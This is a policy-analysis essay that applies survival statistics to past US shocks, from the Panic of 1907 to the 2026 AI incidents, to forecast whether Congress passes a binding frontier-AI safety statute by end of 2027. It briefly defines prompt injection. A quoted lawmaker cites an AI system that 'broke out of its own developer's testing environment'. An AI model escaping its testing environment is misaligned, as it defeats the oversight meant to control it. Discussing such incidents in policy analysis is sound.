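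Deadlines seem to help. Congress or a court had set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average. The average for the other 49 works out at about 100 months. However, for at least three of the nine, Congress had excused OSHA from some of the usual steps, such as public comment, which also saved time. Congress may also set deadlines mainly for rules it already agrees on.

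The 93-month average is too low as a forecast for a new standard because it covers only finished ones. When GAO reported, OSHA had been working on standards for silica dust since 1997, the toxic metal beryllium since 2000 and walking surfaces since 2003. It finished all three in 2016 and early 2017, 13 to 19 years after starting.

Agencies abandon some rules before finishing them. In 2006 a federal safety board urged OSHA to write a rule on combustible dust, which can explode in factories. Two years later a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia. In April 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that OSHA still had no rule, almost six years after the warning. OSHA dropped the project in 2017. A study of completed rules would leave this case out, although the refinery explosion was the sort of shock that people expect to lead to a rule.

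OSHA could in theory respond much faster by issuing emergency standards without the usual procedure, provided the courts allow them. As of 2012, it had not issued one since 1983 because it found the legal test too hard to meet. It issued one for health workers in June 2021, almost seventeen months after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked another, which would have required staff at large companies to get vaccinated or be tested.

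OSHA also takes 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, and two to five times as long as some other regulators, according to *GAO Chief*, a trade press report in EHS Today on the same Senate hearing.

Legal scholars have long argued that American rulemaking in general has "ossified". Since about 1980, presidents and Congress have required agencies to send drafts to the White House for review, compare costs with benefits and study the effects on small businesses. Critics say these steps discourage agencies from writing rules and tempt them to issue informal guidance instead, which needs no public comment.

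Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied large sets of rules and found little support for the claim that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They concluded that agencies issue many rules fairly quickly and that procedural requirements may even speed them up, though this effect seems to fade or reverse for proposals that have been pending a long time. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), they again found no sign that procedure systematically delays agencies. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a similar result from 1992, when Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules and found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

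The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* disputes another of the Yackees' articles, which covered 1950 to 1990. It argues that the people who know an agency's work are the best judges of how long is too long, and that a great many of them describe the delays as a serious problem. Expert opinion is weaker evidence on speed than a count of rules, but it bears on whether the delays did any harm.

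The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Agencies issue hundreds of rules a year and most are routine, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how long a costly rule that an industry opposes will take. GAO looked only at significant standards from OSHA, a slow agency. The Yackees' 2010 finding about ageing proposals also covers only the period after an agency publishes a draft, which for OSHA was 39 of the 93 months. A rule written in response to a shock is likely to be contested and may need a new legal basis, so it is probably closer to the rules GAO studied. The cyber incident-reporting rule is an example.

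### Two datasets on AI

The studies above cover older kinds of shock. Two self-published datasets are attempts to do the same for AI, and the median from each is easy to misread.

The first, published online in 2026, measures how long the United States, the EU, Britain and China took to respond to six AI milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction. For each milestone, the analyst recorded when a capability appeared, when a government first formally acknowledged it, and when a binding rule took effect. The total lag runs from the first date to the last, so it combines the enactment and implementation lags. The data end in December 2025, and the analyst treated milestones without a binding rule by then as censored.

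The analysis gives two median delays for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The longer one combines related milestones, so the shorter one presumably counts each milestone separately. The choice matters because a government can respond to several releases with one regulation. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, 8.5 months after ChatGPT came out and 5 months after GPT-4, so counting the releases separately adds two short delays to the data.

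Merging the language models also seems to move the start back to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The dates below reproduce the published figures for both China and the EU.

| Government | Months | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Interim measures apply, August 2023 |
| China | 8.5 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Interim measures apply, August 2023 |
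| China | 31 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Synthetic media rules apply, January 2023 |
| EU | 32.1 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, August 2025 |
| EU | 62.2 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, August 2025 |

If this reconstruction is right, the merged version has only three cases for China. The country took about 9.5 months to respond to self-driving vehicles and 31 to respond to language models, and it had no binding rule on protein prediction by the end of 2025. The median is therefore the delay for language models. The analysis presents the EU's 32.1 and 62.2 months as a lower and an upper bound, but both periods end on the same day and differ only in which release they are counted from.

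ChatGPT is the better starting point for a study of shocks, because few people outside the field noticed GPT-3 in 2020. But starting earlier is reasonable for measuring how long a capability went unregulated. Neither median is a sound basis for a forecast, because three to six cases per government are too few.

The dataset has no median for the United States or Britain because too few of the milestones had led to a binding rule there. Adding older milestones would lengthen the record further. The analyst knew of no direct regulatory response to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern AI boom, or to AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

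The second dataset, the Governance Lag Index, comes from Failure First, a project on the safety of AI systems that control robots and vehicles. Its early version lists 90 failures and weaknesses that became public between 2013 and early 2026. For each, the compilers looked for the dates when the first public record appeared, the first non-binding guidance was issued, the first binding law was made, and a regulator could first enforce that law. The index is the time from the first date to the last.

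Only nine of the 90 events reached enforcement, with a median lag of 2,032 days, about five and a half years. That median excludes the other 81 events, which is the same error as averaging only the shocks that led to statutes.

The 90 events are not equally old, which makes the figure of 81 without enforcement look worse than it is. No event that became public after the summer of 2020 could have waited 2,032 days by the time Failure First compiled the data, so some of the 81 may be moving toward enforcement at the same pace as the nine that reached it. If all 90 were the same age, the median for the whole set would be unknown, because far fewer than half have reached enforcement. Estimating a hazard rate would allow for the differences in age.

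The dates are also uneven. The shortest lag, 65 days, followed a near-miss between a Waymo self-driving car and a school bus, which led to a recall. The American road safety regulator had been able to order recalls for decades, so this lag measures how quickly it used an existing power, while the index is meant to measure how long a regulator takes to acquire one. The longest lag, 3,008 days, concerns racial bias in software that predicts reoffending.

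Another example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The index counts 873 days from the attack's first public description in September 2022 to a binding law, the EU AI Act's ban on certain uses of AI. The ban covers prompt injection only indirectly. The index uses the date the ban began to apply, 234 days after the act was signed.

The two datasets lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI law is slow. The milestone analysis calls AI timelines compressed, because federal regulation of aviation came 23 years after the first flight. Failure First calls them long, because its figure of five and a half years exceeds the one to three years that a new type of aircraft needs for approval. Neither aviation figure measures how long governments took to act after an air crash. The 23 years start in 1903, when there was no airline industry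 to regulate, and aircraft approval is routine work for an agency that already has staff, powers and a procedure.

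## Whether one delay fits all the cases

The table below orders 22 American shocks by the time it took to pass a lasting statute, meaning one that changed rules or agencies instead of only providing money or a stopgap. Delays are in days from disclosure, up to 4 December 2026. A plus sign marks a censored case, meaning a shock with no lasting statute by that date. The executive acts column excludes inquiries and voluntary pledges, and a dash there means that no qualifying act came before the statute. The last six rows cover treaties and other governments.

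| Shock | First executive act | First lasting statute or treaty | First enforceable rule under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | Within an hour | 45 | On signing |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | 73 | 134+ | None |
| Personnel office breach, 2015 | 8 | 197 | On signing |
| Chinese nuclear spying, 1999 | Before disclosure | 213 | 361 (agency opens) |
| Aldrich Ames, 1994 | 71 | 235 | On signing |
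| Enron, 2001 | 207 | 240 | On signing |
| Mythos, 2026 | 56 | 241+ | None |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 20 | 251 | 491 |
| Equifax, 2017 | – | 259 | 379 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | 34 | 298 | 362 (agency opens) |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 20 | 312 | 2,013+ |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | 1 | 674 | By 1,039 |
| Snowden, 2013 | 226 | 727 | 907 |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | 113 (withdrawn) | 800+ | None |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2005 | 397 | 937 | On signing |
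| COVID-19, 2020 | 1 | 1,064 | On signing |
| Crash of 1929 | 1,229 | 1,311 | On signing |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 2 | 1,365+ | None |
| CIA domestic spying, 1974 | 423 | 1,403 | During 1979 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 334 | 1,465+ | None |
| Morris worm, 1988 | 12 | 2,141 | On signing |
| Panic of 1907 | 2 | 2,254 | 2,582 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 60 | No treaty | None |
| Fukushima (Germany), 2011 | Within days | 142 | On signing |
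| Chernobyl (first two treaties), 1986 | – | 151 | 182 |
| ChatGPT (European Union), 2022 | 120 (Italy) | 561 | 1,341 (model duties) |
| SARS (WHO), 2003 | – | 803 | 1,556 |
| COVID-19 (WHO), 2020 | – | 1,584 | 2,059 |

SolarWinds has no row because adding one would count the 2022 reporting law twice. Gagarin's flight and the Soviet atomic test are missing because they led mainly to funding. The Colonial Pipeline entry in the last column stops at 10 November 2026, when Mascellino found the reporting rule still listed as pending at the White House.

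### The spread among American statutes

Histories of these shocks usually feature ten of the seventeen laws: the PATRIOT Act, the laws that followed Ames and the Chinese spying case, Sarbanes-Oxley, the Space Act, the incident-reporting law, Dodd-Frank, the USA FREEDOM Act, FISA and the Federal Reserve Act. Their enactment lags range from 45 to 2,254 days (74 months), a fiftyfold difference. The median is 305 days and the mean is 640.

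The median depends on which cases are included. Dropping any one of the ten moves it only to 298 or 312 days, but the next longest lag is 674 days, so adding a few cases with long lags can raise it sharply. Adding the crash of 1929, the Morris worm and the wiretapping story of 2005 raises it to 674 days. Adding the personnel office breach, the anthrax letters and Equifax instead lowers it to 259. All six are reasonable inclusions. With these six and COVID-19, the median of the seventeen cases is 312 days, close to the original figure, but only because the short and long additions roughly cancel out.

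The starting date matters as much. Measuring the reporting law's delay from SolarWinds instead of Colonial Pipeline raises the median for the ten cases to 378 days. Measuring the two spy cases from earlier dates raises it to about 700 days. These dates are 1985 for the Ames case, when he began selling secrets, and 1995 for the Chinese warhead case, when American intelligence saw the evidence.

An analyst also has to choose which law counts. *Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017), a dissertation covering 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades, found that crisis laws are longer and pass faster than other laws. The PATRIOT Act fits this pattern well. Because the dissertation studied only laws that passed, it doesn't show how often a crisis leads to one.

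### Counting the shocks that are still waiting

The median of 312 days leaves out the five American shocks that have no lasting statute. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, includes them. It counts each one as still without a lasting statute for as long as analysts have observed it, then drops it from the calculation.

Each time a law passes, the estimated share of shocks without a law is multiplied by the fraction of waiting shocks that still lack one. The PATRIOT Act passed on day 45 and left 21 of 22 shocks waiting, so the estimate became 21/22, or 95 per cent. The Hugging Face break-in drops out of the calculation at day 134, leaving 20 shocks waiting. The next four laws came on days 197, 213, 235 and 240, so the estimate is multiplied by 19/20, 18/19, 17/18 and 16/17. Most of those numbers cancel, and their product is 16/20. Because of this cancelling, the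 whole table needs only six steps.

| Days since disclosure | Shocks waiting at the start | Laws in the period | Fraction left waiting | Estimated share with no law at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–134 | 22 | 1 | 21/22 | 95% |
| 135–241 | 20 | 4 | 16/20 | 76% |
| 242–800 | 15 | 6 | 9/15 | 46% |
| 801–1,365 | 8 | 3 | 5/8 | 29% |
| 1,366–1,465 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 21% |
| 1,466–2,254 | 2 | 2 | 0/2 | 0% |

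The estimated share of shocks still without a law first falls below one half on day 727, when Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Including the five shocks that never led to a law in the data more than doubles the median, from 312 days to 727. At the end of the first year, an estimated 56 per cent of shocks still had no law. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for sampling error, gives a range of roughly 34 to 78 per cent, which is wide because there are only 22 cases.

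The share of shocks with no law after a year is probably even higher than 56 per cent. Most of the older shocks are in the table because a famous law followed them, and nobody has compiled a list of the forgotten ones. If the table had missed as many shocks as it contains, and none of the missing ones had led to a law within a year, the share would be 79 per cent.

Lags can also be made to look too short. *A Bayesian Split Population Survival Model for Duration Data* (2019) addresses this problem in political data where researchers have recorded unfinished cases as finished. Counting the first statute after each shock, even one that only provides money or a stopgap, has a similar effect here. Salt Typhoon would count as answered after 89 days, when Congress paid for the removal of Chinese equipment. The Lehman lag would shrink to 18 days and the 1907 lag to 221, and the Kaplan-Meier median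 would fall from 727 days to 259.

### Why one number is not enough

A long median can mean that laws are slow or that many never come. Statisticians separate the two with a model that medical researchers call a mixture cure model, because some patients are cured and never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p · Sᵤ(t)

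Here S(t) is the share of all shocks without a law at time t, and p is the chance that a law ever comes. Sᵤ(t) is the share still waiting at time t among the shocks that will eventually get one. Political scientists call models of this kind split-population models. *Splitting It Up*, which presents software for them, gives the example of research on whether and when democracies revert to authoritarian rule. Ordinary duration models assume that every democracy will eventually fall.

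The two numbers can give the same result after one year and very different results later. Suppose that only half of all shocks ever lead to a law, and that 88 per cent of those laws come within a year. After a year, the share with no law is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 56 per cent, the same as in the table. Suppose instead that every shock eventually leads to a law, and that each year 44 per cent of the shocks still without one get one. The share with no law after one year is again 56 per cent. But a shock that has waited a year has an 11 per cent chance of ever leading to a law in the first case, while in the second a law is certain. After five years, at least half of all shocks would still have no law in the first case, against about 6 per cent in the second.

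The table fits neither of these worlds well. In the first year, 44 per cent of the shocks got a law, but in the second year only 18 per cent of those still without one did, so the chance did not stay constant. Yet the share without a law fell below half by day 727, which could not happen in the first world.

Estimating p requires watching for longer than the slowest eventual law would take. Otherwise, as Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain, a case that will never have the event looks the same as one that has not had it yet. In their example of a leukaemia trial, the survival curve was still falling when they cut the data off after one year, and it gave no sign of a cured group. With more than seven years of data, the curve ended in a long flat stretch. Of the five American shocks without a law, ChatGPT has gone the longest without one, at 1,465 days. Two laws in the table took more than 2,100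 days, so it is too early to conclude that any of the five will never lead to a law.

A test in the tutorial confirms this. It computes (1 − N/n)ⁿ, where n is the number of cases and N is the number of events in a window just before the last event. The window is as wide as the gap between the last event and the end of observation. A value below 0.05 suggests that the follow-up was long enough. In this table the longest observation ends with a law, the Federal Reserve Act, so the window has zero width, N is 0 and the value is 1.

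A single judgement about the Morris worm can reverse that result. If the computer-crime provision of 1994 is too remote from the worm to count as a response, 13,911 days have passed without a law. The Kaplan-Meier curve then levels off at 11 per cent instead of falling to zero, and the test value drops almost to nothing, as if the follow-up were ample. The estimate of p would therefore depend on whether a senator's wording from 1990 counts as a response to the 1988 worm.

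### Seven explanations

**Existing authority** explains the quickest acts in the table, from the grounding of aircraft to the guarantee of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. It also helps when the law was a response to something else. After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI told the European AI Office as well as the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although the Commission could not yet impose fines under the model rules. But governments often leave such powers unused. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law that had also been available to Hoover throughout the crisis. Only Italy stopped ChatGPT under a privacy law that every EU country shared. Presidents needed no one's consent to restrain their own intelligence agencies, but they took 423 days to do so after Hersh's story and 226 after Snowden's disclosures.

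Existing powers might also make a new law seem less urgent, which would fit the Morris worm and Silicon Valley Bank. Colonial Pipeline is a counterexample, since the pipeline directives came after 20 days and the reporting law still followed.

**Ready proposals** fit the differences in delay better than most of the other explanations. The laws after September 11, the personnel office breach, the anthrax letters and Colonial Pipeline drew heavily on bills or schemes that predated the shock. These four have a median lag of 224 days, against 727 for the other thirteen. But the laws after Ames, the Chinese spying case, Enron, Equifax and Sputnik took between 213 and 298 days without a ready bill. The count also depends on how a ready proposal is defined. The text of Sarbanes-Oxley, the law after Enron, was new, but the SEC Historical Society traces its ideas to thirty years of conclusions by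 congressional committees and expert panels.

A finished proposal can also fail. Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law* describes how bankers and officials met secretly on Jekyll Island in November 1910 to work out what became the Aldrich plan. The plan was before Congress by 1912 but did not pass. Congressional committees objected that it gave bankers too much power, since the government would have appointed only six of the 46 board members. A federal breach-notification law has been ready since 2003 but has not passed either.

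**Sunset clauses** determined when the USA FREEDOM Act and Britain's surveillance law passed. They cannot explain most of the delays in the table, because few shocks concern a law that is about to expire. Expiry does not always lead to reform either. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 and no new law followed within five months, and Congress renewed the phone-records power in 2011 without reform.

Several slow laws passed after a second shock, such as the bank closures of 1933. Sarbanes-Oxley became law 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure. The September 11 laws and the Space Act needed no second shock. The later Sputniks did not change Eisenhower's mind about spending. The new AI incidents and the resignation of September 2026 led to a voluntary accord but no law.

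Many second shocks would also occur by chance. If comparable events arrive at random about once a year, at least one will occur in 86 per cent of two-year waits but in only 39 per cent of six-month waits. A second shock will therefore usually precede a slow law, even if it did nothing to help the law pass. To show that the shock mattered, an analyst would need evidence that it changed votes, as WorldCom's disclosure evidently did.

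**Elections** raise the same problem, since every wait of more than two years includes a federal election, and six of the seventeen laws took that long. The 1912, 1932 and 2008 elections clearly mattered because they gave power to a party that wanted reform. The SEC Historical Society lists the approaching 2002 election among the pressures on Republicans. But the Space Act passed before any election, through what NASA's *65 Years Ago* calls bipartisan agreement between a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. FISA passed almost two years after the 1976 election. The 2016 and 2024 elections stopped or reversed responses already under way.

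**A clear culprit** is the weakest of the seven. Congress created the nuclear security agency because of an account that was later discredited, and it passed the Bioterrorism Act six years before the FBI named a suspect. After Snowden's disclosures, nobody doubted which agency had collected the phone records, yet reform took two years. The Option Space, the newsletter that proposed the five conditions for treaties, argues that the dispute over where COVID-19 came from hindered cooperation. That is plausible for relations between the United States and China, but governments still adopted the amended health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement while the dispute continued.

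**Organised opposition** seems to delay the rules that follow a law more consistently than the law itself. Banks fought the capital rules proposed in 2023 until new regulators withdrew them. Companies asked for a narrower incident-reporting rule, and CISA invited further comments in February 2026, four months after the legal deadline for finishing the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). When it came to passing laws, FISA took 1,403 days although almost every senator voted for it, and the Aldrich plan failed although the banks wanted it.

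Opposition can also end for reasons unrelated to the shock. The Option Space describes how the chemical industry lobbied against limits on CFCs for about ten years, until DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. The time it took to reach the Montreal Protocol therefore partly reflects how long DuPont needed to develop them, and not only how governments responded to the ozone hole.

These explanations are hard to separate. The Option Space says its own five conditions "overlap messily", and the shortage of cases is a bigger problem with seven explanations. It is also easy to assume a proposal was ready because the law came quickly.

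### Within one type and across types

The kind of response predicts the delay better than any of the seven explanations. Among the 21 executive acts in the American rows, the median delay is 34 days, and the middle half fall between 2 and 207. Among the 17 lasting statutes, the median is 312 days, and the middle half fall between 240 and 1,064. These ranges don't overlap, though a few executive acts took longer than a typical statute. Laws that mainly provided money were generally faster than the lasting statutes. They took between 7 and 241 days after September 11, the anthrax letters, Lehman's failure, Salt Typhoon and four health emergencies.

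Still, knowing the type of response removes only part of the uncertainty, because delays vary widely within each type. The slowest lasting statute took fifty times as long as the quickest, while the median statute took nine times as long as the median executive act. Among treaties, the two Chernobyl conventions took 151 days and the reactor safety treaty took about 2,970.

Eight statutes fall between day 197 and day 312, which is the closest the cases come to a regular delay. No other period of that length in the table contains more than two. The laws after Ames, the Chinese spying case, the personnel office breach and Colonial Pipeline were all parts of annual intelligence, defence or spending bills, so the calendar effect in the two spy cases probably also explains the timing of the other two. That effect applies only to provisions that negotiators are willing to include, and in 2021 they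 left the reporting mandate out of the defence bill.

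## Using the record to forecast AI law

A forecast needs a question that an outsider could settle without argument. One example is whether the United States will enact a statute by 31 December 2027 that puts binding safety duties on the companies developing the most capable AI models.

A forecaster can borrow a definition of "binding" from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, a question about 2025. A law counted only if it named AI and did something enforceable, such as setting mandatory standards or banning a use. Executive orders, research funding and study committees did not count. The crowd's last forecast was 1 per cent, and no such law passed. The definition excluded the Take It Down Act because that law governs the publication of images, not AI systems. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the same act as enacted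 AI legislation, so a looser definition would have produced a different answer.

### The conditional chance

Let S(t) again be the estimated share of shocks without a lasting statute after t days, and let T be the day a law comes. If no law has come by day s, the chance that one comes by day t is

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = 1 − S(t)/S(s)

Of the shocks with no law by day s, a fraction S(t)/S(s) will still have none by day t.

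The Hugging Face break-in was public by 23 July 2026, so 4 December was day 134 and the end of 2027 is day 526. The Kaplan-Meier estimate from the 22 American shocks gives S(134) = 0.955 and S(526) = 0.560, where S(t) is the probability that no response has come by day t. If none had come by 4 December, the chance of one by the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.560/0.955, or 41 per cent. Greenwood's formula gives a range of roughly 19 to 63 per cent.

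The months already passed hardly change the forecast, because only the PATRIOT Act took less than 134 days. If we ignored them, the forecast would be 44 per cent. The months from February 2027 will matter much more, because eight of the laws came between day 197 and day 312, which for the break-in means 5 February to 31 May 2027.

If no law has passed by the start of June 2027, the formula gives no chance of one passing that year, because none of the American laws came between day 312 and day 674. That gap is an accident of the small sample, so a forecaster could instead use the second-year rate of 18 per cent, which gives a chance of about 11 per cent for the remaining seven months.

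### Other sets of comparable cases

The 22 shocks include spy scandals and a satellite launch as well as company failures. A frontier AI statute would impose lasting duties on an industry, so the closest matches are the shocks where a reform law imposed such duties or would have to: Enron, Equifax, Colonial Pipeline, Lehman Brothers, the crash of 1929, the panic of 1907, Silicon Valley Bank, Salt Typhoon, ChatGPT and Mythos. Most of the other laws reorganised government, restrained it or gave it new powers.

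| Comparable cases | Waiting after day 134 | Laws by day 526 | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American shocks | 20 | 8 | 41% |
| Shocks calling for duties on an industry | 10 | 3 | 33% |
| The other shocks | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Shocks since 2010 | 9 | 3 | 37% |
| All, plus 22 forgotten shocks | 42 | 8 | 19% |
| Industry shocks, plus 10 forgotten ones | 20 | 3 | 16% |

The first four percentages account for Mythos by dropping it from the calculation at day 241 in groups that include it. The last two rows also assume that as many shocks have been forgotten as remembered, and that none of the forgotten ones led to a law by day 526.

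The sorting of cases is open to dispute. For example, the law that followed the anthrax letters put duties on laboratories, many of them private. Moving that one case into the industry group raises that group's figure from 33 to 39 per cent and lowers the other group's from 50 to 44.

The estimate also depends on which shock starts the count. Counted from the Mythos announcement in April 2026, 4 December was day 241 and the end of 2027 is day 633, which gives a 27 per cent chance. Counted from ChatGPT's release, 4 December was day 1,465, and the estimate is zero because the only two laws that took longer than that both came after day 2,100. Two cases are too few to support that estimate. Leaving ChatGPT aside, reasonable choices give estimates between 16 and 50 per cent.

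### Adjusting for the present case

Adjusting the starting figure is justified only where the AI case differs from a typical one. Every American law in the comparison needed a president's signature, and several built on existing drafts, so the starting figure already reflects the average effect of both.

The AI bills are further along than is usual after a shock. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes months of negotiation between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, over a draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in the week the break-in became public. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the bill, cited an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" in a statement released by Trahan's office. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the policy window opened,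 so it could be introduced within days.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills ready for a vote had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Three of the older shocks with ready proposals still had no law at day 134, but all three had one by day 312. Three cases sorted with hindsight are too little evidence to treat a law as certain, so multiplying the odds of a law by 1.5 seems enough.

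**Congress changes hands on 3 January 2027.** On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, put the Democrats at up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim expects Republicans to defy the president more readily after such a defeat, and members of both parties to fear the AI industry's campaign money less. The change in Congress is the strongest reason to raise the forecast, and a fair guess is that it doubles the odds of an AI law.

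Democrats will not control the White House, but divided government has not prevented quick laws in the past. Of the seventeen lasting statutes, eight passed when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, with a median delay of 246 days. The other nine passed under one party's control, with a median delay of 1,064 days. Divided government probably did not cause the shorter delays, since presidents wanted or accepted most of those eight laws, while several of the slower ones passed only after a different president took office.

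A federal AI bill needs the president's signature unless Congress overrides his veto, and Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump keeps his veto. By Hashim's seat numbers, an override would need the votes of eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted.

Trump's record on AI companies is mixed evidence about whether he would support an AI law. Bullock reports that on 12 June 2026, 66 days after the Mythos announcement, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. This shows that the administration has no principled objection to controlling AI companies. But because Trump can already act this way, he may see little need for a statute that sets out procedures he must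 follow. Since then he has preferred the voluntary accord.

State law is another obstacle. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision Obernolte wanted and Trahan conceded. The three leading bills in December dropped it, and Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act. The new majority has little reason to restore the provision, although it is the concession most likely to attract this president. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 accounts for a president somewhat less willing than most.

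The starting value in the table below is about halfway between 33 and 16 per cent, the two industry figures.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry shocks, allowing for some forgotten ones | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| Bills already drafted | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| New majority in Congress | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| President's signature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 38% |

The multipliers are judgements, and the last one, for Trump's willingness to sign, matters most. If he were as willing as the average president, the forecast would be 50 per cent. With a multiplier of 0.3, it would be 23 per cent. Applying the original three multipliers to the lowest starting figure, 16 per cent, gives 25 per cent, and applying them to the highest, 50 per cent, gives 64 per cent. So 38 per cent is a defensible forecast, but so is anything from a quarter to somewhat over a half.

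### Enacted is not in force

The forecast is very different if the question is when companies must comply. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft start 18 months after enactment, so the president would have had to sign it by the end of June 2026 for them to apply by the end of 2027. The chance that the draft's measures will apply by then is therefore zero, except for the emergency power to halt a model. If the law were enacted on day 312, at the end of May 2027, most of its duties would apply to companies from late November 2028.

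Even after that date, the duties may be hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed the cyber incident-reporting law, nobody has settled what counts as a reportable incident. It also notes that under a proposed federal scheme for testing models before release, the testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The scheme would therefore bind companies only as far as the testing agency had the staff to keep up.

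### Published forecasts

Forecasting platforms have asked several questions about AI law, mostly with earlier deadlines and looser definitions. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) gives the crowd's forecast of a law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks on AI models. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025) shows the forecast for the same question ten points lower by November. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had 820 forecasters, covers a narrower window.

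Manifold's play-money market *When will a national law be in force in the US* is about a law that requires safety evaluations or licences. The real-money markets are Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and a Polymarket question that Miller (2026) describes in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance |
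|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Law, regulation or order mandating safety checks | 20 January 2029 | 35% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | The same | 20 January 2029 | 25% |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Safety law in force | 1 January 2028 | 64% |
| Solflare | March 2026 | Law restricting language-model products | 1 January 2027 | 32% |
| Miller | 30 May 2026 | Federal AI safety bill signed | 31 December 2026 | 13% |
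| Metaculus | July 2026 | New safety duty by statute or order | 31 December 2026 | 21% |

The Manifold figure of 64 per cent is the least reliable. Only four people had traded, and they gave a higher chance of a law by 2029 than by 2030, which is inconsistent because a law passed by 2029 would also have passed by 2030. The Polymarket question drew more interest, but Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists only 597 traders and about $96,000 of bets. The market on Solflare would also pay out on a law that only barred chatbots from certain uses, such as dealing with customers, which may explain part of its higher price.

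To compare the Polymarket price with the 38 per cent estimate, a forecaster has to extend it to the end of 2027. A 13 per cent chance over the last seven months of 2026 becomes 31 per cent by then if the rate stays constant. The price predates the break-in and the midterm elections, both of which should have raised it. The two methods therefore give fairly close results, though a constant rate is a crude assumption and the market's traders may have been guessing.

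Hashim gives no percentage but is much more confident. He expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him. That would fall within the period when most of the quick laws came. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that alarm about social media after 2016 never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation and left the platforms to judges and juries. Adding social media to the industry group as another shock without a law lowers the group's figure from 33 to 29 per cent.

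### Whether the past is a guide to AI

All these numbers depend on governments treating AI roughly as they treated banks, pipelines and spies. Some people who work on AI risk think this comparison is wrong and leaders will move faster. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting, because their own lives were seldom at stake. A sufficiently powerful AI system could kill everyone, including them. If they come to believe this, the argument goes, they will treat it like the threat of war and act before a catastrophe. Governments understood what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had exploded one.

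The record offers some support for the idea that legislators may respond sooner when a shock affects them personally. Members of Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, the quickest of the laws in the record, while the anthrax letters kept some of them out of their offices. California's legislators passed the first breach-notification law after hackers had reached their own payroll data.

The atomic bomb is a poor example, though, because leaders who feared the weapon hurried to build it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on terms. Sputnik also led mainly to more spending and new agencies. Treating AI like a possible war could therefore speed up spending on AI rather than limits on it. The argument also depends on leaders believing in a danger they have not experienced, and people rarely change their minds because of a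 forecast. Alarm about extinction did rise sharply in September 2026, and the first result was a voluntary accord.

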